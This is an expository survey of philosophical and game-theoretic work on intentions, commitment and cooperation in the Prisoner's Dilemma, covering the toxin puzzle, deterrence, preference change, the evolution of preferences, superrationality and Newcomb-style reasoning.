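
In most of these cases the disposition lasts long enough to produce the unwelcome act. The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked whether a rational person could even form the intention to perform such an act. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), an eccentric billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay them $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The payment depends only on that intention, so they are free to change their mind afterwards and not drink the toxin.

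Most people would gladly suffer a day's illness for $1,000,000. But *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem* points out that, once the intention exists, drinking is unnecessary and would be irrational. A rational person knows this at midnight and so expects not to drink, which makes it hard to see how they can also intend to. Kavka doesn't allow them to solve this by making a bet that would penalise them for not drinking, or by hiring a hypnotist.

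People can't form an intention just by wanting to. In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Gerald Dworkin describes forming an intention as committing oneself to action and belief. Someone who says "I will drink it" while expecting to pour it down the sink has not made that commitment.

A cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Column can read Row's intentions and will cooperate only if Row intends to. Row gains 2 from Column's cooperation (the counterpart of the money) and loses 1 by cooperating in return (the counterpart of the illness). Row would accept both together, but needs only the intention to get Column to cooperate.

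On Gauthier's account of plans, the person should drink. They can't plan to intend to drink and then not drink, so their best plan is to intend to drink, collect the money and be ill for a day. Parfit's position leaves them free to pour the toxin away, but it may also leave them without the money. A person who can somehow intend to drink and then fails to do so does best, because the billionaire pays for what the person intends at midnight. Newcomb's predictor is harder to beat in this way, since it forecasts what people will choose.

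### Lewis and Gauthier on nuclear retaliation

Kavka's puzzle grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, which involves a similar intention. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable protection against nuclear attack. The nation is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate.

To see why the intention can be worth having, suppose peace is worth 10 to the nation, an attack is worth 1, and an attack followed by useless retaliation is worth 0. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is one half without the intention and one tenth with it.

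- Without the intention: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 1) = 5.5
- With the intention, and retaliating if attacked: (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9

The nation should form the intention to retaliate if it can. But if it is attacked anyway, retaliating lowers its payoff from 1 to 0 and kills a great many people.

Gauthier thought in 1984 that retaliating would nevertheless be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out Gauthier's reasoning. Forming the intention to retaliate maximizes expected utility, so it is rational, and if an intention is rational, so is the act intended. On this reasoning, it is not always rational to maximize. The philosopher Anthony Kenny instead concluded that forming the intention was wrong.

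David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed with Kavka that it could be right for a nation to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out. Gauthier had called this inconsistent. He argued that calling an act irrational means saying that nobody should perform it, and that someone who accepts a policy can't say this of the acts it requires. Lewis answered that forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He called it "the sad thing" that the right act may cause the wrong one.

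Parfit adds that the intention to retaliate deters the enemy, so the policy doesn't really require the retaliation, which is only an unwelcome side-effect of the intention. The same applies to promises, although a promise-keeper expects to have to act and a successful deterrer doesn't. If the later act were needed to bring the benefit, it would not be bad for the agent.

Lewis saw a problem with his own view. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so to intend to retaliate, the nation's leaders may have to give themselves a desire to retaliate. Retaliating would then satisfy that desire, and would be rational after all. Lewis replied that if the new desire clashes with everything else they want, satisfying it is rational only in a minimal sense.

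He also doubted that the puzzle had anything to do with actual nuclear policy. A government may be able to deter attacks by pretending to have the intention, by making retaliation automatic, or by leaving its enemies unsure what it will do. It then doesn't need an intention that would be irrational to carry out.

By 1994 Gauthier had narrowed his position. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier's earlier theory covered both assurances and threats, while his later one covered only assurances. A farmer who keeps his word gets 3, more than the 2 he would have got without giving it. A nation that carries out a failed threat gets 0, less than it could have got in any event without making the threat. It is easier to believe that one should stick to a plan that has worked than to one that has failed. However, Lewis's reply still applies to the farmer, because giving the assurance and keeping it are also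 two separate acts.

### MacIntosh's dilemma

Duncan MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's agents can't rationally keep their agreements even by Gauthier's own standard. *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* supposes that the players first show each other their dispositions and then act one after the other. Before anyone acts, Row does best to have a conditional cooperator's disposition, because Column will see it and cooperate. But once Column has cooperated, Row does best to have a defector's disposition, which yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

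Under Gauthier's standard, a rational act is one that comes from the most beneficial disposition. If Row can drop the cooperative disposition at this point, the most beneficial disposition is now the defector's, so the standard requires Row to switch. Column can work this out in advance and won't cooperate, so both get 2.

If Row can't drop the disposition, Column can rely on it and both get 3. But Row would now be better off without it and keeps it only because Row can't escape it. In *Two Gauthiers?* (1989), MacIntosh compares such a disposition to a hypnotic compulsion or a deadman's switch. It was sensible for Row to acquire the disposition, but acting on it is irrational, because it explains why Row cooperates without giving Row a reason to.

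MacIntosh accepts that Row has an excellent reason at the start to want a permanent disposition, since nobody would trust one that Row could discard. But it doesn't follow that Row has any reason to act on it later, when Row would be glad to get rid of it.

Richmond Campbell suggested that we should judge dispositions before individual choices. If we judge choices first, we end up with people who choose well each time but have a disposition that serves them badly. MacIntosh answers that Campbell's order creates the opposite problem, because people then have the disposition that serves them best but make choices that don't.

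MacIntosh's word "forced" may seem too strong, because an honest person who can't bring herself to steal from a friend is not usually acting under compulsion. But she probably doesn't want to steal, whereas Row wants the 4 and is prevented from taking it.

Gauthier could avoid the first half of the dilemma by insisting on version (B) of his principle, under which Row should act on the cooperative disposition because it has benefited Row overall, even though another disposition would be more beneficial now. But version (B) also implies that a woman about to be rescued should die over a coconut. If Gauthier adopts version (C) to avoid that implication, he faces MacIntosh's objection again.

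### Resolute choice and stable intentions

The philosopher Edward McClennen tried to show that an agent can stick to a plan without a mechanism that forces it to and without acting against its own preferences. His *resolute* agent carries out a plan because it has adopted that plan. A resolute Ulysses would decide to sail past the Sirens and do so without the ropes.

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) separates an agent's preferences for outcomes, each considered on its own, from its preferences for acts. Row prefers the outcome worth 4 to the one worth 3. But when the time comes to act, Row may prefer to cooperate, because cooperating completes the plan that persuaded Column to cooperate. On this account, Row always does what it most prefers to do at the time. McClennen therefore thinks it may be misleading to call such an agent a *constrained* maximizer.

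He admits that most theorists would reject preferences that depend on context in this way, and agrees that some such preferences are irrational, but suggests that others are useful and hence rational. He also holds that rational people who know that their partners are rational owe it to *themselves* to cooperate, because each does better that way, so he is not asking Row to sacrifice anything for the group.

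MacIntosh asks why Row should keep to the resolution if Row still wants the shortest possible prison sentence. If Row on balance prefers to defect, keeping to the resolution is irrational. If Row ranks the outcomes one way and the acts that produce them the other way, Row's preferences are incoherent. McClennen can reply that they look incoherent only to someone who ignores how Row reached the choice. That may be right, but his step from "useful" to "rational" is very close to the one Parfit rejected, and a critic who didn't accept it from Gauthier is unlikely to accept it from McClennen.

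In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman starts from the fact that people have limited time to think. They settle questions in advance so that they can make further plans and coordinate with others, which they could not do if they reopened every question whenever they had to act. It is therefore reasonable to have fairly stable intentions. Someone who has decided to take the morning train can rationally go to the station without reconsidering, even if they would have chosen a later train had they checked the timetable again.

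A habit of not reconsidering would help many people keep their agreements. But Row has known about the extra payoff all along. Reconsidering takes no effort, and there is no new confusion or passing temptation to guard against. The person in the toxin puzzle has all morning and much of the afternoon to notice that the money has already arrived. Bratman himself doesn't think it would be rational to drink the toxin. So his account explains why rational people don't constantly revise their plans, but it doesn't show that they should carry out a plan after reconsidering it and seeing that dropping it would be better.

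### Three limits on self-change

These cases involve three different obstacles to changing oneself, and what overcomes one of them may do nothing about the others.

A *psychological* limit stops someone from forming the disposition, as in the toxin puzzle. Gauthier thought that leaders who believed retaliation irrational would be unable to intend it. Parfit considers this too strong in general, because the man who takes the drug knowingly makes himself irrational. Parfit grants that it may often be harder to become disposed to do what one thinks irrational, and that drugs and hypnosis have drawbacks. Intending the act might be easier if one could first believe it would be rational, but that belief is also hard to acquire if the only reason to hold it is that holding it would be useful.

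A *causal* limit stops someone from keeping the disposition until it is needed. The farmer may sincerely give his assurance and find, two weeks later, that he is no longer willing to help. Habit or an outside penalty might hold him to his assurance. This limit is often the one that worries partners most, because they can see that he is sincere and still doubt that he will be willing to help after his own harvest.

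Someone who faces a *rational* limit cannot endorse the act when the time comes. The threat-ignorer has formed her disposition and kept it, and it is strong enough to make her refuse. She lacks only a good reason to refuse. More willpower would not give her one, and it would make her more likely to die.

A partner who wants cooperation has no direct interest in the rational limit, because Column gets 3 from Row's cooperation whether Row considers it sensible or a compulsion. But among agents who know that they are rational, the rational limit can bring back the psychological one. As Gauthier points out, someone who expects to be rational when the time comes to act can't sincerely assure anyone that they will do something they believe would be irrational. People who were brought up to be trustworthy before they considered whether doing so was rational may not have this difficulty.

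MacIntosh recommends that agents who do think about it change what they want. If Row came to prefer cooperating with other conditional cooperators, even if that meant a longer sentence, Row could cooperate freely and would have no reason to abandon the disposition after Column had cooperated.

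## Changing one's preferences instead of constraining one's choices

An agent who takes MacIntosh's advice changes what it wants but not how it chooses. It then cooperates for the ordinary reason that it most wants to.

An agent that changes its preferences is then playing a different game, but its old preferences may have given it a reason to acquire the new ones. To distinguish the old preferences from the new, we use *material payoff* to mean what an agent gets on the original scale from 4 to 1, whatever it now wants.

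### Sen's cooperative rankings

In *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), the economist Amartya Sen described two ways a moral person might rank the outcomes. In the table, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and the agent's own move comes first.

| Preferences | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | DC | CC | DD | CD |
| Assurance | CC | DC | DD | CD |
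| Other-regarding | CC | CD | DC | DD |

An assurance player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, but still defects against a defector. Guilt produced this ranking in the stag hunt. An other-regarding player prefers CC to DC and CD to DD, so it cooperates whatever the other player does.

Sen pointed out that if two people with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences both acted as though they had one of the moral rankings, each would get the outcome they actually rank second instead of the one they rank third. He concluded that people should bring one another up to have moral preferences, or to act as if they did.

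This is good advice for a community that can educate all its members. MacIntosh asks whether one person acting alone would have reason to take it. Suppose the players can see each other's preferences. Row's material payoffs are then:

| Row's preferences | Column has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences | Column has assurance preferences | Column has other-regarding preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 2 | 4 |
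| Assurance | 2 | 3 or 2 | 3 |
| Other-regarding | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Row loses 1 by becoming other-regarding if Column has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, because Column will exploit Row. Row also loses 1 if Column is other-regarding, because Row could have exploited Column. MacIntosh concludes that someone with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences can't rationally adopt other-regarding ones. He doesn't mention the middle column, where Column has assurance preferences. There the change benefits Row, because an assurance player will cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate.

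Assurance preferences are safer. They do worse than Prisoner's Dilemma preferences only against an other-regarding partner, where Row gets 3 instead of 4. But two assurance players may still fail to cooperate, because each chooses without seeing the other's move. If one moved first and the other could see the move, the first would cooperate and the second would follow.

Sen thought that the players' knowledge of each other's preferences and rationality would give them the assurance they needed. MacIntosh disagrees, because wanting both players to cooperate is different from wanting to cooperate whatever the other does. Suppose guilt lowers the value of exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 2.5, and Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability c. Cooperating is worth 1 + 2c to Row and defecting is worth 2 + 0.5c, so Row cooperates only if c is more than two thirds. If Row learns that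 Column has the same preferences, Row learns only that Column needs the same assurance. In the High and Low game, Sobel's hyper-rational players were stuck in the same way.

### The preferences MacIntosh recommends

An agent might try to keep its Prisoner's Dilemma preferences and add a stronger preference for acting as an other-regarding person would. MacIntosh shows that if the agent puts both sets in a single list, its preferences conflict. Mutual cooperation ranks first as something to contribute to and sixth as an outcome to have, so the agent prefers it to exploiting a cooperator and also prefers the reverse. Sen could reply that an agent's ranking of what is good for itself needn't match its ranking of what to do. But MacIntosh wants the agent to act on all its preferences, which requires giving up the old ranking.

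He recommends replacing it with the following preferences, from strongest to weakest:

1. To defect against anyone the agent knows or expects to defect, and against anyone who cooperates, or defects, unconditionally.
2. To have both players cooperate.
3. To cooperate with exactly those partners who choose as if their own two strongest preferences were 1 and 2, unless the agent expects them to defect.
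4. To defect while such a partner cooperates.
5. To cooperate while the partner defects.

Suppose Row and Column both have these preferences and know it, but each chooses in private. Row has no reason to defect under the first preference, since Column isn't an unconditional player and Row doesn't expect Column to defect. Cooperating satisfies Row's third preference whatever Column does, while defecting could satisfy only the fourth, so Row cooperates. Column has the same reasons, so Row can also expect mutual cooperation. Assurance players had no preference like the third, which is for an act and depends on what kind of player Column is.

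An agent with the new preferences also does better by the standard of its old ones. It gets 2 from an unconditional defector, 4 from an unconditional cooperator and 3 from another agent with the new preferences. If it had kept its Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, it would get the same from the first two but only 2 from the third. If a fifth of the population had the new preferences, adopting them would therefore raise an agent's average payoff by 0.2 per meeting.

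The agent behaves like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, including in exploiting trusting people, but its motive is different. It changes its preferences because doing so best satisfies the old ones, and it cooperates because doing so best satisfies the new ones. Once Column has cooperated, Row does not want to change back, because defecting would now satisfy only Row's fourth preference. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's solution fails because a disposition that left Row still wanting the 4 would lack this advantage.

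MacIntosh (1991) argues in *Preference's Progress* that a set of preferences is rational to have only if having a different set would not satisfy the original preferences better. Prisoner's Dilemma preferences fail this test whenever other people can see what one wants and some of them would cooperate if one's preferences were different. On this view, the prisoners stay in jail because they make the mistake of keeping their preferences.

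### Can people change what they want?

MacIntosh admits that preferences may not be under direct rational control. Few people could stop wanting money just because someone offered them a reward for doing so. People can work on their wants indirectly, for example by spending time with different people or practising generosity until they enjoy it, but this takes time. A prisoner who must answer the prosecutor tomorrow can't do this, although someone who expects many dilemmas over a lifetime might.

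The change also has to last. Judged by Row's old preferences, though, the best pill would make Row want to cooperate only until Column had moved, then wear off so that Row could take the 4. Column will cooperate only if it can tell that the pill lasts long enough. Other people therefore need to know how stable Row's new preferences are as well as what they are, and stability is harder to judge from someone's face.

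### Do the new preferences serve the old ones?

Row changed its preferences to get a shorter sentence, but it may no longer care about the shorter sentence by the time it comes. It is therefore unclear whether the change has satisfied anyone. Sobel's person who can become rich only by ceasing to want wealth would have the same problem, because they would not care about the fortune once they had it.

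MacIntosh took up this problem in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993). One possible answer is that people often want things they won't be there to enjoy. Someone who makes a will wants a particular friend to have the house, and that preference is satisfied if the friend gets it after the owner dies. Row's old preference was likewise for a shorter sentence, not for the pleasure of having one. This is a convincing account of what it takes to satisfy a preference, but it is less comforting to a person who would have to give up their deepest attachments.

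A further objection is that a reason to *have* a preference may not be a reason to prefer the thing itself. Parfit made a similar point against Gauthier by saying that a useful belief can be false. MacIntosh is less exposed to this objection than Gauthier, because a desire to cooperate can't be false in the way a belief can. But anyone who thinks, as Sobel does, that desires should respond to the merits of their objects will say that Row, however shrewdly it changed its preferences, has still found nothing good about cooperating.

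The rule can also recommend alarming preferences. In Chicken, suppose Row visibly comes to prefer crashing to swerving. Column then has to swerve, and Row gets 4. If both drivers make this change, each does what they now prefer, so they crash and get 1 each.

MacIntosh saw that his view might not settle at all what one should want. In *Categorically Rational Preferences and the Structure of Morality*, he argues that only some initial preferences are rationally permissible, and that agents who start with these and choose rationally will never acquire immoral ones. If so, the drivers' trouble begins with preferences they shouldn't have had. But this makes his account of morality depend on a theory of which initial preferences are permissible, and that theory can't be derived from the instruction to maximize.

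### Recognizing "agents like me"

Constrained maximizers had a problem because their definition of a suitable partner referred to itself. MacIntosh designed his list of preferences to avoid this. The third preference picks out partners by their first two preferences, neither of which mentions the third. Row can therefore identify a suitable partner by checking only those two.

Even if the description is sound, the players may still both defect, because Row's first preference is to defect against anyone it expects to defect. Suppose Row and Column have identical preferences but each happens to expect the other to defect. Each then defects, and both expectations turn out to be correct. MacIntosh's argument for cooperating assumes that Row doesn't expect its partner to defect.

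He has still made some progress. Assurance players need positive evidence that the other will cooperate, whereas MacIntosh's players cooperate unless they have a reason for suspicion. That could be enough for cooperation between strangers with no history, but probably not between two people who have heard bad rumours about each other.

### Preferences that nobody chose

Most people get their preferences from their genes, their parents and the people around them rather than choosing them, so preferences can change from one generation to the next without voluntary control. Frank's account of guilt and anger relied on this kind of process.

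In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study changes in preferences, an approach later called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. People act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common. A person who hates exploiting cooperators may be content with a payoff of 3, but that preference will become rarer if people who take the 4 have more children or imitators. In Güth and Yaari's example, the players knew each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity survived.

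Under the standard test, a preference is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group of newcomers with a different preference could not spread. Roughly, this means that when nearly everyone has the preference, those who have it get higher material payoffs than a few newcomers with any other preference would.

Suppose a proportion a of the population has assurance preferences, the rest have Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, and people meet at random.

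- *If preferences are visible*, assurance players can cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. They average 3a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + a, and the others get 2. Assurance preferences spread however rare they are at first.
- *If preferences are hidden*, assurance players can't choose whom to cooperate with. If they all cooperate, they average 1 + 2a and the others average 2 + 2a, which is always 1 more. When a is 0.8, for instance, the averages are 2.6 and 3.6.

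In the hidden case, the assurance players' share of the population falls to two thirds. At that point, with guilt set as before, they stop wanting to cooperate because they are too likely to meet a defector. Everyone then defects and gets 2. Assurance preferences can survive, but they no longer affect what anyone does.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved much more general results in 2007. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be *efficient*, meaning that no other way of behaving would give everyone more if they all adopted it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation. If preferences are hidden and people meet at random, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Every *strict* equilibrium, in which a player who switches alone does worse, is also stable, and this includes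 mutual defection.

Cooperation can still break down when preferences are visible. In a population of assurance players, other-regarding people do equally well, since everyone gets 3, so their numbers may grow by chance. If their share of the population reaches u, a newcomer with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences can exploit them and get an average of 4u + 2(1 − u) = 2 + 2u. This is more than 3 once u passes one half, at which point there are too few assurance players to keep defectors out.

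### A little visibility

Real preferences are partly visible. Dekel and his colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing the other player's preferences could destabilize an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose newcomers join a population of defectors, who get 2 from every game. The newcomers recognize each other with probability v, cooperate only when they do, and never mistake a defector for a newcomer. When two newcomers meet, each loses v on average by cooperating and gains 2v from the other's cooperation, for an average of 2 − v + 2v = 2 + v. They get 2 against defectors, so they do better than the defectors for any v above zero.

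This depends on the signal being reliable when it comes. *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable, however often the players receive it. Mistakes matter so much because rare newcomers seldom meet each other. If newcomers make up 1% of the population and always recognize each other, they gain an average of 0.01 per meeting by cooperating. If they also mistake 2% of the defectors for newcomers, they lose about 0.02 per meeting through these mistakes. Gauthier's constrained maximizers have the same problem when they are rare.

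### When like meets like

Cooperative preferences can spread even when nobody can see them, provided that people with the same preferences tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2013) studied this case in *Homo Moralis*. People meet relatives and others from their own area, school, religion or culture more often than chance would predict, and many of those they meet got their preferences from the same source as they did.

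Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an *index of assortativity*, σ. For a very small group of newcomers, it is the probability that a newcomer's partner will be another newcomer. It is 0 if people meet at random, 1 if they meet only their own type, and one half for siblings.

They asked which preferences would be stable, allowing for almost any that people might have, and found a family that they call *homo moralis*. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from doing x when the other player does y, someone in this family maximizes:

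(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first part is the person's own material payoff. The second is what they would get if the other player did the same. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the person's *degree of morality*. At 0 the person is purely selfish, and at 1 they do whatever would be best if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull compare the latter to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow.

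Their main result is that evolution favours a degree of morality equal to the index of assortativity. When nearly everyone has that degree of morality, a rare newcomer would do best by behaving as the others do, and so can at most do equally well.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the two numbers come to match. Defecting raises a person's own payoff by 1, and this gain has weight 1 − κ. Cooperating raises the payoff the person would get if both did the same from 2 to 3, and this gain has weight κ. Homo moralis therefore cooperates if κ is more than one half.

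Cooperators do better than defectors if σ is more than one half, the same threshold as for κ, whether cooperators are rare or common. A rare cooperator among defectors averages 3σ + 1(1 − σ) = 1 + 2σ, while the defectors get 2. A rare defector among cooperators averages 2σ + 4(1 − σ) = 4 − 2σ, while the cooperators get 3. If σ is 0.6, for example, rare cooperators get 2.2 against the defectors' 2, and rare defectors get 2.8 against the cooperators' 3. For siblings, σ is one half, so cooperating and defecting do equally well.

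In other games, behaviour changes more gradually. Alger and Weibull analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, in which homo moralis always defects when κ is at most one quarter, always cooperates when κ is at least two thirds, and chooses at random in between. The table compares this game with Chicken, using the earlier payoffs but leaving out the removable steering wheels.

| Degree of morality | Chance of cooperating in the 7, 5, 3, 2 dilemma | Chance of going straight in Chicken | Average payoff in Chicken |
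|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Homo moralis differs from an altruist in the High and Low game. An altruist who expects the other player to choose Low also chooses Low, because matching is better for both. Someone with a degree of morality above one half still chooses High, because High is what both should choose. Two such people would solve a problem that Sobel's players couldn't, but either would get nothing with a partner who chose Low.

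The theorem shows less about motives than it may seem to. Newcomers who behave exactly like the existing population get the same payoffs whatever they feel, so evolution doesn't select between a moral person and one with a fixed habit of doing the same thing. Selfish people can survive for the same reason. If σ is 0.4, both homo moralis and purely selfish people defect in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

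It also gives no reason for an individual with hidden preferences to become moral. Cooperators do well when σ is high because they tend to meet other cooperators, but a defector who decides to become a cooperator doesn't change which partner they are about to meet, so they only lose 1. Causal decision theorists make the same point about one-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

### Choosing partners

Alger and Weibull take the pattern of meetings as given. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let preferences influence both who pairs with whom and how people then behave. They found that the stable preferences combine efficiency with *homophily*, a liking for partners with the same preferences. People with such preferences do well because they can bring about the like-with-like matching that Alger and Weibull assumed.

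In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators who seek each other out get 3 each, while the defectors are left to play one another and get 2 each. A defector can then gain by becoming a cooperator, because it can get a better partner. But the cooperators have to be able to recognize the change, and they have good reason to be suspicious of anyone who has just made it.

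## Cooperating with those who reason as you do

A defector who reforms has to convince the cooperators that the change is real. Two players who already reason alike don't need to change, and each may be able to predict the other's choice from its own reasoning.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, argued that players who reason alike, whom he called *superrational*, should cooperate even if they play once, never meet and can't communicate. According to *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015), Anatol Rapoport had already argued that the symmetry of the game would lead rational players to the same act, and so to mutual cooperation.

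### Hofstadter's argument

With the payoffs used here, the argument runs as follows:

1. Both players are rational, face the same situation, and know this about each other.
2. If reasoning alone settles what to do, it leads both of them to the same answer.
3. So either both will cooperate or both will defect.
4. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect.
5. A rational player picks the better of the results that are still possible.
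6. So both cooperate.

Hofstadter supports the second step with an example from arithmetic. A schoolgirl in one state and a schoolboy in another both divide 507 by 13. If they do it correctly, both get 39, and nobody thinks that one answer caused the other. Suppose the girl first writes 49, then finds her mistake. She now expects other people to have written 39 too, but she doesn't think her correction changed what they wrote.

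He says the same about a player whose opponent's move is already in a sealed envelope. The player can't change the move but can infer it, because the opponent has already followed the same reasoning to the same answer. He admits that saying "if I choose to cooperate, everyone will" is misleading, since the players are working out an answer rather than picking whatever they like.

Sobel's hyper-rational players could accept the first four steps and still defect. They also know they will both do the same thing. But each asks what would happen if it alone did something different, and concludes that it would get 4 instead of 3. Hofstadter's players think this question doesn't apply to them.

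A superrational player draws a conclusion from what it already has in common with the other player, without binding itself, acquiring a disposition or changing what it wants. A constrained maximizer benefits because others can see its disposition and respond to it. Two superrational players could cooperate unobserved in separate cells, though each must know how the other reasons. Someone who now reasons like Sobel's players would have to change to become superrational, which brings back the earlier questions about whether anyone could detect the change.

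### When the common answer is to roll a die

Players who reason alike sometimes do best by randomizing independently, each cooperating with the same probability p. In the ordinary dilemma, each expects 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + p, so both should cooperate for certain. In Sobel's "stretched" dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator yields 8, the expected payoff is 2 + 4p − 3p². This is highest when p is two thirds, giving each player about 3.33, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. They can do this without the shared coin that constrained maximizers lacked, but with one, each could expect 4.

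Hofstadter's own example is the Platonia dilemma. A trillionaire writes to twenty rational people who can't contact one another and offers a billion dollars to anyone who sends a telegram, provided nobody else does. If they all send one, or none of them does, nobody wins. Superrational players each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up. Somebody wins about 38% of the time, which gives each player a chance of just under 2%.

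Nineteen times out of twenty, a player rolls a number that means not sending, and can then win only by sending anyway. Hofstadter answers that someone who would send anyway never really decided to follow the die. For people with weaker wills, he suggests a button that rolls the die and acts on the result at once. So superrational players in this game need either the resolve that McClennen recommended or a precommitment. They need neither in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where they learn nothing new between deciding and acting.

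### The letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter tested his idea on twenty friends, with money from *Scientific American*. He wrote to them and asked each to telephone him with a single choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would be their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. He told them to consult nobody and to try to get as much money as possible for themselves, whatever the others got. He also told them that they were all about equally bright.

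| | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty cooperate | $57 | – |
| One defects | $54 | $95 |
| Six cooperate and fourteen defect (the actual result) | $15 | $43 |
| All twenty defect | – | $19 |

Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem but defected, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Robert Axelrod, who had shown how well cooperative strategies do when the game is repeated, defected without hesitation.

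Even the cooperators mostly disappointed him, because they cooperated for what he considered the wrong reasons. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international magazine to record him as a defector.

Scott Buresh reasoned more like Hofstadter. He assumed that other people's minds worked like his own, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of them would cooperate. He then worked out that he would earn more by defecting, and defected. His estimate was close, as six of the twenty cooperated.

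The argument is about ideal reasoners, so the result doesn't refute it. Hofstadter later wished he had stressed the players' rationality in the letter. But the result does show how hard the first premise is to satisfy. The players were clever and had the same letter, yet they didn't converge on one answer or on one way of looking for it. A lone superrational player among them would have done better by defecting.

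### A replica in the other cell

To remove any doubt that the players reason alike, philosophers imagine that the prisoners are exact replicas, so both will do the same thing. Cooperating then seems to lead to 3 and defecting to 2. But neither prisoner's choice affects the other's, so each would still gain 1 by defecting.

These are the arguments for taking one box and for taking both in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis went further and claimed in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the connection in a table. Suppose each player can take £1,000 or leave it, and each receives £1,000,000 if and only if the other player leaves the £1,000.

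| | Column leaves the £1,000 | Column takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Row leaves the £1,000 | £1,000,000 each | Row £0, Column £1,001,000 |
| Row takes it | Row £1,001,000, Column £0 | £1,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Row's payoffs are the same as those of someone facing Newcomb's two boxes. Column's move takes the place of the prediction. It needn't come before Row's, and Column needn't be trying to predict anything, as long as Row's move is good evidence of Column's. Lewis concluded that cases in which evidential and causal decision theory disagree are less exotic than Newcomb's story suggests.

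Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways. Newcomb's predictor has a record of success, whereas Row usually has to guess how closely Column's thinking resembles Row's own. Defecting is also Column's dominant act, which gives Row a reason to expect it regardless of any resemblance between them.

### The three-quarters threshold

An evidential reasoner can have reason to cooperate even with an imperfect replica. Suppose Row thinks Column's move will match Row's with probability p, whichever move Row makes.

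- Cooperating is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p.
- Defecting is worth 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p.

Cooperating is better if 1 + 2p > 4 − 2p, which means that p must be more than 3/4.

| Chance that the moves match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9/10 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. It is 5/7, or about 71%, in Hofstadter's game but only 50.05% in Lewis's, because the £1,000 a player gives up there is small beside the million. So an evidential reasoner should leave the £1,000 even if she sees very little resemblance between the players.

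If Row is a causal reasoner, it defects at every value of p. Like Sobel's players, it takes Column's chance of cooperating to be the same whatever Row does, so defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating. Row defects even if it is certain that Column is a replica. It then expects Column to defect too, leaving Row with 2, but regards this as bad news about the situation rather than the result of a bad choice.

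The chance that Column cooperates must be more than 1/2 higher if Row cooperates than if Row defects, since the two chances are 3/4 and 1/4 when p is 3/4. An agent who could visibly become a cooperator needed the same difference. But the visible change *makes* the partner more likely to cooperate, while the evidential reasoner only *learns* that the partner is more likely to. Causal theorists think this distinction is decisive.

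### Whether people cooperate with those like them

The psychologist Ilan Fischer has proposed that people decide roughly as the evidential reasoner does. According to his theory of *subjective expected relative similarity*, a person cooperates in a one-off dilemma if they think the other player's similarity to them exceeds the game's threshold. In his experiments, people cooperated more when they thought the other player was more like them.

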